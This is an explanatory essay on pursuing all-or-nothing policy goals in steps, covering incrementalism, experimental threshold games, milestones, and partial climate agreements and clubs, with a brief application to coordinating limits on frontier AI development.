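# Reaching all-or-nothing policy goals in steps: building blocks, staged commitment and small coalitions that grow

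## Goals that pay only above a threshold, and three ways to approach them in steps

A threshold goal yields little or no benefit until effort or participation reaches a certain level. A bridge is the standard example, because it carries no traffic until it is finished. Economists and lawyers also call such goals "lumpy" or "indivisible". They are difficult for governments, which rarely commit to a large project all at once. Legislatures approve money one year at a time, and treaty partners wait to see what the others will do. Governments usually proceed in steps, which works well for most policies. With a threshold goal, however, they can spend a great deal and stop just before the benefits would have begun.

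### Incrementalism and its benefits

Incrementalism means making policy through small, reversible steps and correcting them as results come in. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic defence of it in a 1959 essay, "The Science of 'Muddling Through'". He was arguing against the method that public administration textbooks then recommended, in which officials rank their values, list every possible policy, analyse them all and pick the best. Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation*, a University of Texas teaching page, summarises his objections. Officials cannot rank values in the abstract, because nobody can say in general whether a balanced budget matters more than schools. They also cannot separate means from ends, since one party may want a new railway to relieve traffic while another wants the railway itself. And a full analysis takes more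 time than anyone has. Lindblom proposed that officials instead compare a few options that differ only slightly from present policy, adopt one, and then reassess.

The first benefit is learning. Lindblom argued that a policy-maker learns from earlier steps what further steps of the same kind will probably do, and that each new step tests the forecast behind the last one. The policy-maker never has to make a prediction "beyond his or anyone else's knowledge", because no single step has to settle the matter. *DoD should control R&D programs incrementally, not through lifecycle controls predicted up-front* (2020), a post on the American defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk, reprints the passage and applies it to weapons programmes. Their planners must estimate costs over a whole life cycle before work begins, so they have to guess at future technology, threats and even the state of the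 economy.

The second benefit is reversibility. When steps are small and close together, a government can repair a mistake soon after making it.

The third concerns agreement, and it matters most for negotiators. People who disagree about ends can often agree on a particular measure. Lindblom's example, in a section of his essay reproduced in Marketing Variety's *The Test of 'Good' Policy (3b)* (2012), was old-age insurance in the United States. Liberals and conservatives in Congress voted for the same bill to extend it, though liberals may have wanted to strengthen federal welfare and conservatives to weaken union demands for private pensions. He added that labour mediators had described disputes in which the two sides could not agree on criteria for a fair settlement but could agree on a settlement. Insisting on shared aims as well would have started another dispute and gained nothing.

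Critics argued that this approach encouraged timidity. In a second essay, "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through" (1979), Lindblom replied that a quick succession of small changes can transform a policy sooner than a rare large one. Jonathan Bendor's *Incrementalism* (2015), a retrospective on the 1959 essay, concludes that his case against comprehensive planning "has stood the test of time well". But the weakness of comprehensive planning does not show that small steps will do better on every kind of problem.

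### Schulman's objection and the shape of the benefit

Schulman (1975), in *Nonincremental Policy Making*, objected that a theory of marginal adjustment does not fit some policies because they are indivisible and their benefits do not come in parts. His example was crewed space exploration, where a programme that loses its budget with most of a moon rocket built gets none of the benefits of a landing.

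A simple function makes the objection exact. Let x be the amount of effort or participation, T the threshold, and V(x) the benefit:

V(x) = 0 if x is less than T

V(x) = B if x is equal to T or greater

For other goals, the benefit rises steadily, as in V(x) = bx, where every unit adds the same amount b. Funding for clean drinking water roughly follows this pattern over a wide range. If the donor stops early, the people already served keep their water.

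In *Slices and Lumps*, a book on how things divide and combine, the legal scholar Fennell (2019) illustrates a threshold goal with a bridge across a thousand-yard chasm, built in hundred-yard segments. The first nine segments add no value, the tenth adds all of it, and an eleventh would add none. Suppose each segment costs 5 and the finished bridge is worth 100. A builder who stops at nine has spent 45 for no return. If each segment instead added 10 in value, the same nine would be worth 90.

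Below the threshold, a step is therefore valuable only if it makes completion more likely. If a segment raises the chance of finishing the bridge by ten percentage points, it is worth about a tenth of the finished bridge's value, leaving aside the cost of the remaining segments. If it doesn't change that chance, it is worth nothing, even if it looks like progress. The threshold also limits the learning Lindblom described. The builders find out what segments cost and whether the anchors hold, but they can't judge from results whether the bridge was a good idea until it is finished, because an unfinished bridge has no benefit.

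Pure cases are rare, as Fennell concedes. Bridges come in many levels of quality, and a candidate who narrowly loses an election is better placed for the next one than a candidate who loses badly. Many goals follow an S-curve, in which the benefit grows little at first, then climbs steeply, then flattens. For such goals, T stands for the steep stretch, and the argument about steps holds in a weaker form.

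Some disasters also occur only past a threshold. A power grid carries a rising load without trouble until total demand passes a critical level, and then it fails all at once. A fishery can collapse similarly. Fennell describes preventing these disasters as assembling forbearance, which means getting enough users to hold back that the group obtains the single good of "no blackout" or "no collapse". Many proposals to restrain a dangerous technology have this form.

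### Effort, participation and free-riding

For some goals, such as the moon landing, x measures effort, meaning money, labour, equipment or research. For others, x measures participation, and designers can either count members or weight each one by its share of whatever matters, such as emissions or production capacity. The two measures can differ widely. By 2010 the UN climate convention had 194 ratifications, close to one for every state. Yet Falkner, Stephan and Vogler (2010), in *International climate policy after Copenhagen*, noted that five emitters (China, the United States, the European Union, Russia and India) accounted for two thirds of the world's carbon dioxide, and that only the European Union among them strongly supported a binding treaty.

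One rich and determined actor can often make up a shortage of effort by spending more, but a shortage of participation is harder to make up because nobody else can exercise restraint on a missing member's behalf. Others may still be able to pay or press that member to join.

Both kinds of goal attract free-riding, or benefiting from others' restraint or spending without contributing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions that make it tempting: what each member receives depends mainly on what the others do, members give up more by contributing than they get back from their own contribution, and one contribution hardly changes what others give. Each member can then reason that contributing is a loss whether or not the rest contribute. If enough of them reason this way, the group never produces the good. The contribution may be a resource,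 as when people volunteer for military service, or a constraint, as when factories limit their pollution.

A threshold changes this reasoning, partly for the better. Hovi (1986) observed in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision* that a contribution to a lumpy good either decides whether the group gets the good or does nothing for it. The number of contributions required therefore matters a great deal. When someone is drowning beside a crowded dock, one rescuer is enough, but everybody would prefer it to be somebody else, and the larger the crowd, the less likely it is that anyone jumps in. At the other extreme, a quiet Sunday morning in a suburb requires everyone's cooperation, because a single neighbour with a noisy machine can spoil it.

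Suppose a good needs six contributors and exactly six have come forward. None of them can drop out and still enjoy the good, so if each values it more than their contribution, all six have reason to stay. In *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal proved the general result that when exactly the efficient number contribute, the outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by changing course alone. This holds whether or not contributors get their money back when the effort fails. Fennell therefore considers the prospects generally better for all-or-nothing social goals than for the ordinary tragedy of the commons, in which each user gains by taking a little more whatever the others do.

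A threshold makes cooperation easier to sustain once a group has reached it, but does much less to help the group get there. When a good needs several contributors and nobody has come forward, a lone volunteer would contribute and get nothing in return, so having nobody contribute is also a stable outcome. And where every member is essential, each can refuse to join until the others offer it something extra.

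Some experimental evidence suggests that allowing partial contributions helps. *Provision of step-level public goods with continuous contribution* reports a game played by twelve groups of five people. Every member received the same reward if the group's total reached a set level, and no reward otherwise. People gave more when they could choose any amount than when they had to give everything or nothing. A laboratory game with sixty players is very different from a treaty conference, but the result is evidence against the idea that an all-or-nothing goal requires all-or-nothing commitments.

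### Building blocks, staging and minilateral clubs

A building block is a partial agreement, on one sector or issue, meant to combine with others into a larger regime. The term came into wider use in climate diplomacy after the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed to produce a comprehensive treaty. Falkner and colleagues proposed that governments stop waiting for such a treaty and reach separate agreements, on issues such as forests, finance or technology transfer, within a common political framework. They called this approach second-best and acknowledged that combining the agreements into a coherent whole would be a key challenge.

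Staging means committing resources in instalments and deciding before each one whether to continue. Its theory comes from the study of investment. A mining company that pays for test drilling gains the right, but not the duty, to dig the full mine later, and it risks only the drilling money until it knows more about the ore. In 1977 the finance scholar Stewart Myers named such rights "real options", by analogy with options on shares. For a threshold goal, the freedom to stop is also a hazard, because a funder may stop at segment nine, before reaching the threshold.

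A minilateral club is a small group of states that cooperates first and may admit others later. Moisés Naím, then editor of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, popularised the international relations term "minilateralism" in 2009, proposing to bring together the smallest number of countries that can have the largest effect on a problem. David Hume had made a similar point about small groups in the eighteenth century. He remarked that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a shared meadow, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, while a thousand people cannot, because each tries to leave the burden to the rest. *Building Blocks for Global Climate Protection* (Stewart, Oppenheimer and Rudyk, 2013) recommended clubs whose benefits, such as cheaper energy or shared research, go only or mainly to members, which gives other states a reason to join.

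Staged commitment suits goals that require a minimum total effort, because it divides that effort into smaller steps. When a goal requires a minimum level of participation, small coalitions are a better fit, because members can start before settling who else must join. Building blocks divide the subject matter into separate agreements. This can help with either kind of goal, because the efforts made under several agreements may add up to the required total, and a state that would refuse the whole package may still sign one part of it.

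Designers can also combine these approaches. Stewart and colleagues treat the club as one way to build a block. Falkner and colleagues wanted partial agreements among willing states to include "docking stations" that would let other states join later without a new negotiation. A club might also buy the monitoring equipment for a wider agreement in stages, deciding after each trial whether to buy more.

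### Thresholds in the governance of AI

Several goals in the governance of frontier AI (the most capable AI models at a given time and their development) appear to have thresholds. The clearest example is a limit on frontier development itself. Advocates and opponents often agree that it would fail if one major developer stayed out, since that developer would keep advancing and the members would come under pressure to leave. This participation threshold should be measured by computing capacity rather than by the number of members, because a hundred signatories without large data centres would not reach it. The threshold may be less sharp than people suppose. A limit that covered most of the world's advanced computing power might still slow the whole field, in which case the benefit would follow an S-curve.

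Keeping a dangerous model out of general circulation, like keeping a Sunday morning quiet, requires everyone's cooperation. A single leak from any organisation that holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model) can undo the care of all the others. Verification, by contrast, is of little use below a threshold of effort. A government that fears secret violations gains little from inspectors who can find small training runs but miss the largest ones.

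All three approaches face a time limit, because every threshold goal has a window within which the threshold must be crossed for the goal to be worth reaching. With a fast-moving technology, that window may be short. Lindblom's policy-maker had time to wait for results and try again. A stepwise effort to reach an AI limit can run out of time even while each step is going well, or it can stall below the threshold. Reversibility is also a problem, because a government's partners have little reason to count on a step it can easily undo. Can a sequence of steps keep the benefits of incrementalism, which are learning, reversibility and agreement without shared goals, and still cross the threshold in time?

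## Stating the threshold and setting milestones on the way

Anyone planning a stepwise route to a threshold goal has to say where the threshold lies, how sure they are of it, and what participants should have achieved by when. Economists and biologists have studied these choices in laboratory experiments with small groups playing for real money. In most experiments, a group must raise a certain sum, or its members risk losing whatever money they have left. The goal is to prevent a loss, as it is for the users of an overloaded power grid.

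### The collective-risk game

Much of this research uses the "collective-risk social dilemma", a game that the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008. Six students receive €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund and then sees what the others gave. If the fund holds at least €120 after the last round, the players keep the money they haven't contributed. If it holds less, they lose that money with a probability the experimenters announced at the start.

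A fair share is €20, half of what each player has. But if five players give €24 each, the sixth can give nothing and leave with €40, while the others leave with €16 each.

Milinski's team ran the game with three probabilities of loss. When the risk was 90 per cent, half of the groups reached the target and the rest fell only slightly short. When it was 50 per cent, one group in ten succeeded, and at 10 per cent none did. Expected earnings account for much of the difference. A player who pays a fair share in a successful group keeps €20. A player who gives nothing in a group that fails can expect to keep €4 when the risk is 90 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €36 when it is 10 per cent. People have little reason to contribute towards a threshold unless they expect to lose more by missing it than by contributing their share.

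Half of the groups failed even though the risk was 90 per cent and they knew the target to the euro. *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviewed 165 studies and found that 67 used a threshold game of this type, more than used any other game. Groups in these games frequently come close to the target without reaching it.

### Uncertainty about where the threshold lies

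Negotiators seldom know a threshold as precisely as Milinski's players did, and they may also be unsure how bad the loss would be if they missed it. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg reported in 2012 that groups cooperated about as well when they didn't know the size of the loss, but that cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much effort would prevent it.

In a second experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg measured how much uncertainty about the threshold's location a group can tolerate. They put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten cheap chips, which cost €0.10 each, and up to ten expensive chips, which cost €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell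 short of the threshold, every member lost €15.

The threshold was exactly 150 chips for some groups, while for the others a computerised wheel picked it after the game from a range centred on 150, with every value equally likely. The ten players in a group had only 100 cheap chips in total, so reaching 150 also took about five expensive chips from each player. The players practised for five rounds with changing partners and then played once for money. They proposed a group target, announced non-binding pledges, and chose their contributions.

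If a group facing the known threshold is on course to contribute exactly 150, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95 (its price less the €0.05 it would have paid them) but loses €15. Every chip is pivotal, meaning that withholding it is enough to make the group fail. If the threshold could instead lie anywhere between 100 and 200, holding back one chip raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which costs the player €0.15 on average. A selfish player therefore keeps the chip, even though the group would be better off if the player contributed it, because the chip is worth €2 to the ten members together.

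The same reasoning gives a dividing line. Let R be the width of the range, X the loss that each player suffers, and c the net cost of one more contribution to the player who makes it. While the total lies within the range, that contribution lowers the chance of disaster by 1/R. A selfish player will make it if

X/R ≥ c, or equivalently R ≤ X/c

In the experiment, X/c was 15 divided by 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Cooperation should therefore hold when the range is 10 chips wide and fail when it is 20. The formula also explains why uncertainty about the size of the loss did little harm. If the loss might be €10 or €20 with equal chances, the average is still €15, so anyone who decides by the average would make the same decision.

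| Where the threshold could lie | Average saving to the buyer of one more expensive chip (net cost €0.95) | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
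| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None for certain; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

The results follow the prediction closely. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 made almost no difference to whether groups succeeded, but narrowing it from 20 to 10 enabled most of them to succeed. Research that narrows an estimate can therefore have no effect on a negotiation for many years and then suddenly help a great deal. Barrett and Dannenberg add that early warnings of a climate tipping point may come too late to act on.

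Pledges also lost their value when the range was wide. In a questionnaire after the game, players facing a narrow range mostly said their pledge had signalled what they meant to give, while those facing a wide range mostly said they had pledged to get others to give more. Negotiators therefore have some reason to discount generous promises when the threshold's location is poorly known.

When countries know where a catastrophic threshold lies, the danger of crossing it helps enforce a treaty. Barrett wrote in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". When the range of possible thresholds is too wide for that, the parties have to add their own punishment. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

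The players knew the wheel's odds, which real negotiators rarely do. A further threshold experiment at Magdeburg withheld the odds from some groups, and their cooperation suffered most. Groups coped better when members signalled early that they would contribute and share the burden fairly. An uncertain threshold can still be better than none. In another comparison by Barrett and Dannenberg, groups contributed more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced only gradual damage.

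The deterrent also depends on the loss falling on everybody. *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which players could protect themselves individually. Each group of four had two rich players with 120 units of money and two poor players with 80. Over ten rounds, they could pay into a public solution that cost 160 units and protected everyone, or buy private protection for 60 units each. An even split of the public solution would have cost 40 units per player. The group kept 240 units in total if everyone paid for the public solution, compared with 160 if everyone bought private protection.

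The team ran the game with 7,504 people, all students according to the University of Warwick's *International study highlights the costs of allowing the wealthy to opt out*. Corvinus University of Budapest's *Wealthy protect themselves from climate risks* (2026) reports that 62.1 per cent of rich players bought private protection, compared with 32 per cent of poor players. It made no difference whether the rich had earned their money in a task or won it in a lottery. A player who can buy safety for 20 units more than a fair share doesn't have to trust three other people. Likewise, some states can afford sea walls and others can't. A clearly stated threshold will have less effect on a participant who expects to survive missing it.

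### Intermediate targets

A distant deadline makes it easy to put off contributing. Milinski therefore tested a milestone in 2011, in a version of the game that also included rich and poor players. The target was again €120 from six people over ten rounds. Rich players had €40 to spend and €60 in savings, while poor players had €20 and €30. Groups that missed the target had a 90 per cent chance of losing their savings. About half of the 57 groups also had a milestone of €60 by the end of round five. If they missed it, they faced a 20 per cent chance in each of the remaining five rounds of losing a tenth of everything they had.

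The milestone strongly affected early contributions. Giving peaked in round five, and 60 per cent of the all-poor groups, every all-rich group and nearly every mixed group collected the €60 in time. In mixed groups, rich players gave more when the poor gave less, which they hadn't done without the milestone. But contributions dropped in all the groups after round five, and they stayed low in the all-poor groups.

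The effect on the final target was much weaker. All the rich groups reached it with or without a milestone. Among mixed groups, the success rate rose from 60 to 67 per cent. Among poor groups, it rose from none of eight to three of nine, a difference that could easily be chance with so few groups. Mixed groups that failed came closer with a milestone, averaging €113 instead of €97. That would be an improvement if benefits rose steadily with the total, but here they gained nothing from it.

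Rich members can also pay poorer ones to contribute. The Frankfurt School, a German business school, describes a threshold experiment with almost 1,000 participants. Groups whose members could transfer money to each other were over 20 percentage points more likely to reach the goal, and even the rich players ended up better off.

A larger experiment with milestones produced a more discouraging result. In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders* (2026), Milinski and Innocenti ran the original game with 540 students at the University of Nottingham, using pounds and a 90 per cent risk throughout. Thirty groups played without milestones. Sixty groups had four milestones, set at 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the £120 and due by the end of rounds two, four, six and eight. In half of these sixty groups, each missed milestone cost every member £1. In the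 other half, the penalty rose from £1 to £4, £8 and finally £16.

Meeting the milestones cost groups nothing extra, because every pound also counted towards the final target. Yet only nine of the thirty groups with constant penalties and twelve of the thirty with rising penalties met all four. Contributions rose before a check and fell after it. Groups with milestones reached £120 about as often as groups without them.

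Milinski and Innocenti attribute this result to players who give little whatever happens. About a third of the students contributed less than the fair share of £20, and a player's first choice predicted their total well. The penalties didn't noticeably change how many such players there were or how much they gave. The other players usually covered the shortfall, but generally couldn't when four or five of the six gave less than their share. The paper calls the low contributors "extortioners", which implies more of a motive than the data can establish, because a student who gave £18 is classed with one who gave nothing.

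Another fault of the rising penalties was that they came out of the money players needed to reach the target. A group that missed all four milestones lost £29 a head, which left each member at most £11 to contribute and the whole group at most £66. The four groups with the heaviest combinations of penalties all missed the £120 target. A fine that makes a participant less able to catch up can turn a delay into a failure. A missed milestone needs some other consequence, such as an urgent meeting or the loss of a privilege that doesn't help to reach the goal.

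Both milestone experiments suggest that intermediate targets affect the timing of contributions more than the total. Changing the timing can be valuable if early effort makes later effort cheaper or persuades others. In the 34-country game, each extra unit that players gave to the public solution in the first round was associated with an 11 per cent increase in the odds of funding it. This correlation could arise because generous groups give more in every round, but it also fits the evidence that many players watch what others do before deciding.

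### Raising the stakes gradually

The planner can also start with a small task and make it larger once the group has succeeded. In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested this with 256 participants in groups of four at Renmin University in Beijing. In every period, each player received 20 points and could give either a fixed stake or nothing. If all four gave, each got back double the stake. If anyone gave nothing, those who had given lost their stake. The players couldn't talk, and they learned only whether everyone had given.

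Eighteen groups faced a high stake, usually 14 points, in all twelve periods. Another eighteen started at 2 points, stayed there for six periods and then jumped to the high stake. A third set of eighteen climbed from 2 to 12 in steps of 2 before reaching it. All three sets therefore faced the same high stake in the last six periods. In the final period, eleven of the groups that had climbed slowly were still cooperating, compared with six of those that had jumped and three of those that had started high.

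Ye and colleagues explain this by what players believe about one another. Giving doubles the stake if everyone gives and loses it otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if a player thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that all the others will give. In a group of four, each of the other three must be about 79 per cent likely to give, and in a group of twenty the figure would be 96 per cent. Success at 8 points is good evidence that the others will risk 8 again and fair evidence that they will risk 10, but weak evidence that they will risk 14. Raising the stake slowly keeps each new stake close to one that the group has already met.

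Confidence built this way initially carried over to strangers. When the experimenters reshuffled everyone into new groups, those who had built up slowly were 12.2 percentage points more likely to contribute at the start, but their contributions fell when their new partners didn't match them.

Several features of this game favoured gradualism. Nobody could free-ride, because one refusal ended the project for all. The players also didn't know what the next stake would be. Parties to a treaty often know that today's commitment will be the starting point for tomorrow's, which can make them cautious. Milinski and Innocenti report that Carlo Gallier and Bodo Sturm found in 2021 that a rule requiring ever larger contributions could backfire, because people gave less early on to avoid higher obligations later. A 2024 study by Gallier, Sturm and a colleague found that frequent voluntary commitments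 improved cooperation. Negotiators may do better to schedule regular new pledges than to make each pledge the legal minimum for the next.

Gradual change can also be the wrong remedy once a group has stopped cooperating. In 2013, Theo Offerman and Ailko van der Veen tested subsidies for a public good after cooperation had failed. A substantial subsidy worked better when it was introduced all at once than when it was phased in.

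### Paying for one project in instalments

Each stake in the Beijing game was a separate project, but many threshold goals, like the bridge, are one project that contributions build up over time. In 2000 the economists Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews proved that repeated small contributions can complete such a project even when a single round would fail.

Suppose two villages are building a flood wall that costs 100. Every unit that either village spends gives each of them 0.6 in protection, and completing the wall gives each a further 5. If they had to pay all at once, each would owe 50. A village that held back its 50 would lose 30 in protection and the final 5, so it would come out 15 ahead, which gives each village a reason to let the other pay.

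Now suppose the villages pay in five rounds of 10 each, and each stops for good if the other misses a payment. In the last round, a village that holds back saves 10 but loses 6 in protection and the final 5, so both pay. In earlier rounds, a defaulting village loses even more because it also gives up what the other would have spent later, so no single instalment is large enough to be worth withholding.

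In Marx and Matthews's result, the players need to be patient or able to contribute at short intervals, to have similar preferences, and to have a long time to pay. When one round isn't enough, they also need an extra benefit on completion, like the 5 in the example. Without it, a village that held back in the last round would save 10 and lose only 6. Each village would expect the other to default at the end, and so would have no reason to pay in any earlier round.

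John Duffy, Jack Ochs and Lise Vesterlund tested the idea in the laboratory in 2007. People gave more when they could contribute over several rounds than when they had only one. But the increase didn't depend on a bonus for finishing, and it appeared even when players couldn't respond to what others in their group had given. So the threat that Marx and Matthews described apparently wasn't what raised contributions. The result is somewhat encouraging for planners, but it doesn't show that fear of a breakdown will keep participants contributing.

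### From student groups to states

Martin and colleagues found that 92 of the 165 studies in their review used only students, and that about half of the games had fewer than 200 participants. They nevertheless consider threshold games a good match for treaty talks, in which governments pledge to stay on the safe side of a limit. The incentives match, but a government answers to a legislature and may lose office before the next milestone, while a student spends their own money and decides in a minute. Students also see exactly what everyone else has done, whereas governments can sometimes hide what they are doing.

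Some of these differences probably make cooperation lower in the games than in real negotiations. Players could not communicate in 141 of the studies, whereas diplomats talk for years, and communication tends to increase cooperation. In 148, players started with no existing cooperation to build on.

Other differences point the opposite way. In most games people cooperate by giving money to a fund, but many agreements require states to refrain from something profitable, which may be harder. Martin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Cloos, Greiff and Kempa, which found tentative evidence that groups have more trouble reaching a target when players can also take from the fund. Two other studies in the review compared people's generosity in a game with their willingness to pay for real cuts in carbon emissions, and found that one may not predict the other well.

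Losing €15 is a nuisance, while the disasters that treaties are meant to prevent could ruin a country. These higher stakes might make governments take a threshold more seriously, or might instead lead them to spend more on private protection.

The success rate of eight groups in ten is therefore not the chance that a treaty with a known threshold will succeed. The differences between versions of a game are more informative, because the same kind of student played each version and only the rules changed. They are evidence of which rules make cooperation easier among states that face a similar choice.

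### Choosing the number and the milestones

Where the evidence supports a single number, the planner should publish it. If experts agree on a narrow range, the planner should publish the number at its safe end. The Magdeburg groups that faced a range of 145 to 155 contributed close to 155 on average. A number that experts openly dispute won't have the same effect, because participants respond to the loss they actually expect. In that case it is more honest to publish the range and negotiate penalties. For goals that depend on participation, the parties can sometimes create a sharp threshold with a clause that starts the obligations once a stated number have joined.

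Every participant should be able to observe whether a milestone has been met. In the games, each player could check the others' contributions, or at least whether the group had succeeded. Participants can likewise check how much money has been paid into a fund or how many sites inspectors have visited, but they cannot check a milestone such as "substantial progress by 2030". A milestone should also count directly towards the goal, as the £24 due by round two counted towards the £120.

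The planner also has to keep people from treating a milestone as the goal. Of the poor groups in the 2011 game, 60 per cent met the milestone but only a third reached the final target. One safeguard is to publish, for each date, both the total that is on schedule and the minimum from which the target can still be reached. In the Nottingham game, a group that was on schedule after round eight had £96. The six players could add at most £24 a round between them, so any group with less than £72 by then was certain to fail. A group with £80 was behind schedule but could still reach the target by giving faster.

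Policy-makers can estimate the same two figures for a real goal if they know roughly how fast the participants could move at full effort. For a limit on frontier AI, that speed might depend on how quickly governments can train inspectors and fit monitoring equipment in data centres. The second figure gives the date after which participants who started slowly can no longer reach the goal, and they need to know it while they still have time to speed up.

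## Dividing the goal into partial agreements: the climate proposals

Building blocks divide a goal by subject rather than by date, as milestones do. Climate policy is a useful case because scholars explicitly proposed this approach after 2009, governments then did something close to it, and the UN calculates every year how close the combined results come to the goal.

A planner who divides a goal this way needs a common unit for all the blocks. In climate policy the unit is the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, which converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with a comparable warming effect. Suppose a group of countries must cut 30 units, and five agreements promise cuts of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 4. The promises add up to 33, which looks sufficient. But if two of the agreements count the same 4 units, and factories emitting 3 units move to countries outside the agreements,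 the real cut is only 26. In general,

real total = sum of promised cuts − cuts counted twice − emissions that move elsewhere

This assumes every member keeps its promise. Someone also has to do the calculation and be able to get more from the members when the total is too low.

### The "global deal" and its decline

Falkner and colleagues use the term "global deal" for the strategy that climate diplomats had followed since the early 1990s. The diplomats wanted all countries to negotiate, through the UN, one legally binding treaty that would cover the whole problem and apply common principles to all of them. Their model was the ozone regime, in which governments signed a general convention in 1985 and added the Montreal Protocol, with specific targets, two years later.

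Climate negotiators followed the same sequence. They agreed on a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, in which industrialised countries promised to cut their emissions by an average of 5 per cent from 1990 levels. But Kyoto set no targets for developing countries, whose share of world emissions rose from 33 per cent in 1990 to 48 per cent in 2006. The United States never ratified it, partly because the Senate insisted that emerging economies accept targets too. China refused binding limits unless the United States moved first, a standoff that Falkner and colleagues compare to a game of chicken.

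Governments hoped to end this deadlock at Copenhagen in 2009. Delegates from more than 190 countries spent two weeks on a draft full of disputed passages, until a smaller group of leaders took over and wrote a three-page accord. The American president settled the final terms with Brazil, South Africa, India and China at a meeting without the European Union, which had expected to lead the talks. The full conference "took note" of the accord but did not adopt it.

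Falkner and colleagues concluded that the strategy of seeking a single treaty had reached diminishing returns, but they also saw advantages in it. Binding targets are more likely to last than voluntary pledges, so they give a company deciding whether to build a power station that will run for decades a better idea of what the rules will be. Pursuing an ambitious treaty also kept governments talking even after the United States rejected Kyoto in 2001. Anyone who replaces the single treaty with partial agreements has to find another source for these benefits.

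### Partial agreements inside a common framework

Falkner and colleagues proposed separate agreements on finance, forests, technology transfer and adaptation to a warmer climate, subjects on which governments already agreed more than they did on emission limits. For example, about 60 countries were already working together on payments to reduce deforestation, with some $6 billion pledged. Under the old negotiating rule, "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", a dispute about emission targets could have held up that money. With separate agreements, countries could start on forests while the dispute continued.

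Countries could also negotiate emission limits, a harder subject, in parts. Industrialised countries might accept national targets while developing ones promised to use less energy per unit of output. Willing states could go further together, and Falkner and colleagues suggested that the European Union might lead such a group.

This proposal differs from a collection of local initiatives because it has a political framework, built on the UN climate convention. Countries would measure and report their efforts by common rules, so that each could see what the others were doing. The largest emitters could bargain in smaller forums such as the G20. Falkner and colleagues thought that abandoning the international process altogether would remove an important stimulus for stronger policies at home. They left open how to get from the weak Copenhagen accord to such a framework.

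The precedent for these proposals was the trade system. After the United States failed to ratify a comprehensive International Trade Organization in the late 1940s, governments fell back on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which mainly reduced tariffs on manufactured goods. They widened it in successive rounds of talks, and in the 1990s brought it together with services and agriculture under the World Trade Organization. This history is encouraging about working in steps, but trade had more favorable conditions than climate policy does. Exporters gained from each round, so they lobbied for the next one. The process took nearly half a century, but countries that lowered their tariffs late only lost some trade in the meantime, whereas delay in climate policy makes the final goal harder to reach because carbon dioxide accumulates.

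Dividing the negotiation also has drawbacks. In a package deal, a country can give way on emissions in return for money or technology, but separate agreements make such exchanges harder. Falkner and colleagues feared that a government might refuse a concession in one agreement if it couldn't be sure of getting something back in another. Partial membership could also increase free-riding and make companies more worried about competitors in countries that had not joined.

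The political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor gave a more general account of such arrangements in a 2011 article, "The Regime Complex for Climate Change". A "regime complex" is a set of loosely linked institutions that deal with parts of the same problem without a central authority over them. It lies between a single integrated treaty and unconnected efforts. Keohane and Victor argued that governments had created one for climate because their interests differed and they were unsure what emissions cuts would cost. They saw advantages in this looseness because rules can differ between issues and change as governments learn. They proposed judging each complex by criteria such as coherence, accountability and fairness, since some might work badly. Falkner and colleagues had hoped that the parts would eventually form a larger structure, while Keohane and Victor were more willing to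 manage a loose one indefinitely.

### Clubs, linkage and dominant actors

Stewart, Oppenheimer and Rudyk, two legal scholars and a climate scientist, started from a different problem, free-riding. If the only benefit of an emissions agreement is a safer climate, outsiders can enjoy it without cutting their own emissions, even when the agreement is small. The three authors therefore proposed agreements that members would join for other reasons, such as cheaper energy, cleaner air or a commercial advantage, and that would cut emissions as a by-product.

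A simple calculation shows why this should help. Suppose a project costs a country 10 and gives it 1 in climate benefits, with the rest of those benefits going to other countries. The country loses 9, so it prefers to let others act. If the project also saves it 12 in fuel, it comes out 3 ahead whatever anyone else does. Let c be the cost, m the country's own share of the climate benefit and p its other benefits from taking part. The country gains by joining if

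p + m ≥ c

A participant must lose p if it stays out, because otherwise it could get the benefit without paying. *Building Blocks for Global Climate Protection* describes three ways to arrange this.

One is the **club**. An example from industry is Canada's Oil Sands Innovation Alliance, whose members are oil companies that share certain environmental technologies with one another royalty-free. A company that wants the technology has to contribute some. Such a club still has to monitor its members and discipline those who take without giving. The example also shows a limitation, because companies can reduce the pollution from each barrel while producing more barrels.

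The **linkage** route uses an organisation that already exists for another purpose, so nobody has to set up a new one. Officials who care about the climate look for projects that serve both aims, which the organisation can carry out largely with its existing staff, money and rules. For example, a development bank that wants to bring electricity to villages can pay for solar panels instead of diesel generators. Borrowers take part because they want electricity.

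The **dominant actor** route relies on a government or company large enough to set the rules for a whole market. In 2012 the European Union extended its emissions trading system to flights by foreign airlines, which had to comply to serve European airports. Other governments objected so strongly that the Union suspended the rule for intercontinental flights within a year. But the dispute put pressure on the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, and in 2016 its members adopted a worldwide scheme. That scheme requires airlines to offset emissions growth above a baseline, which is weaker than a cap on emissions.

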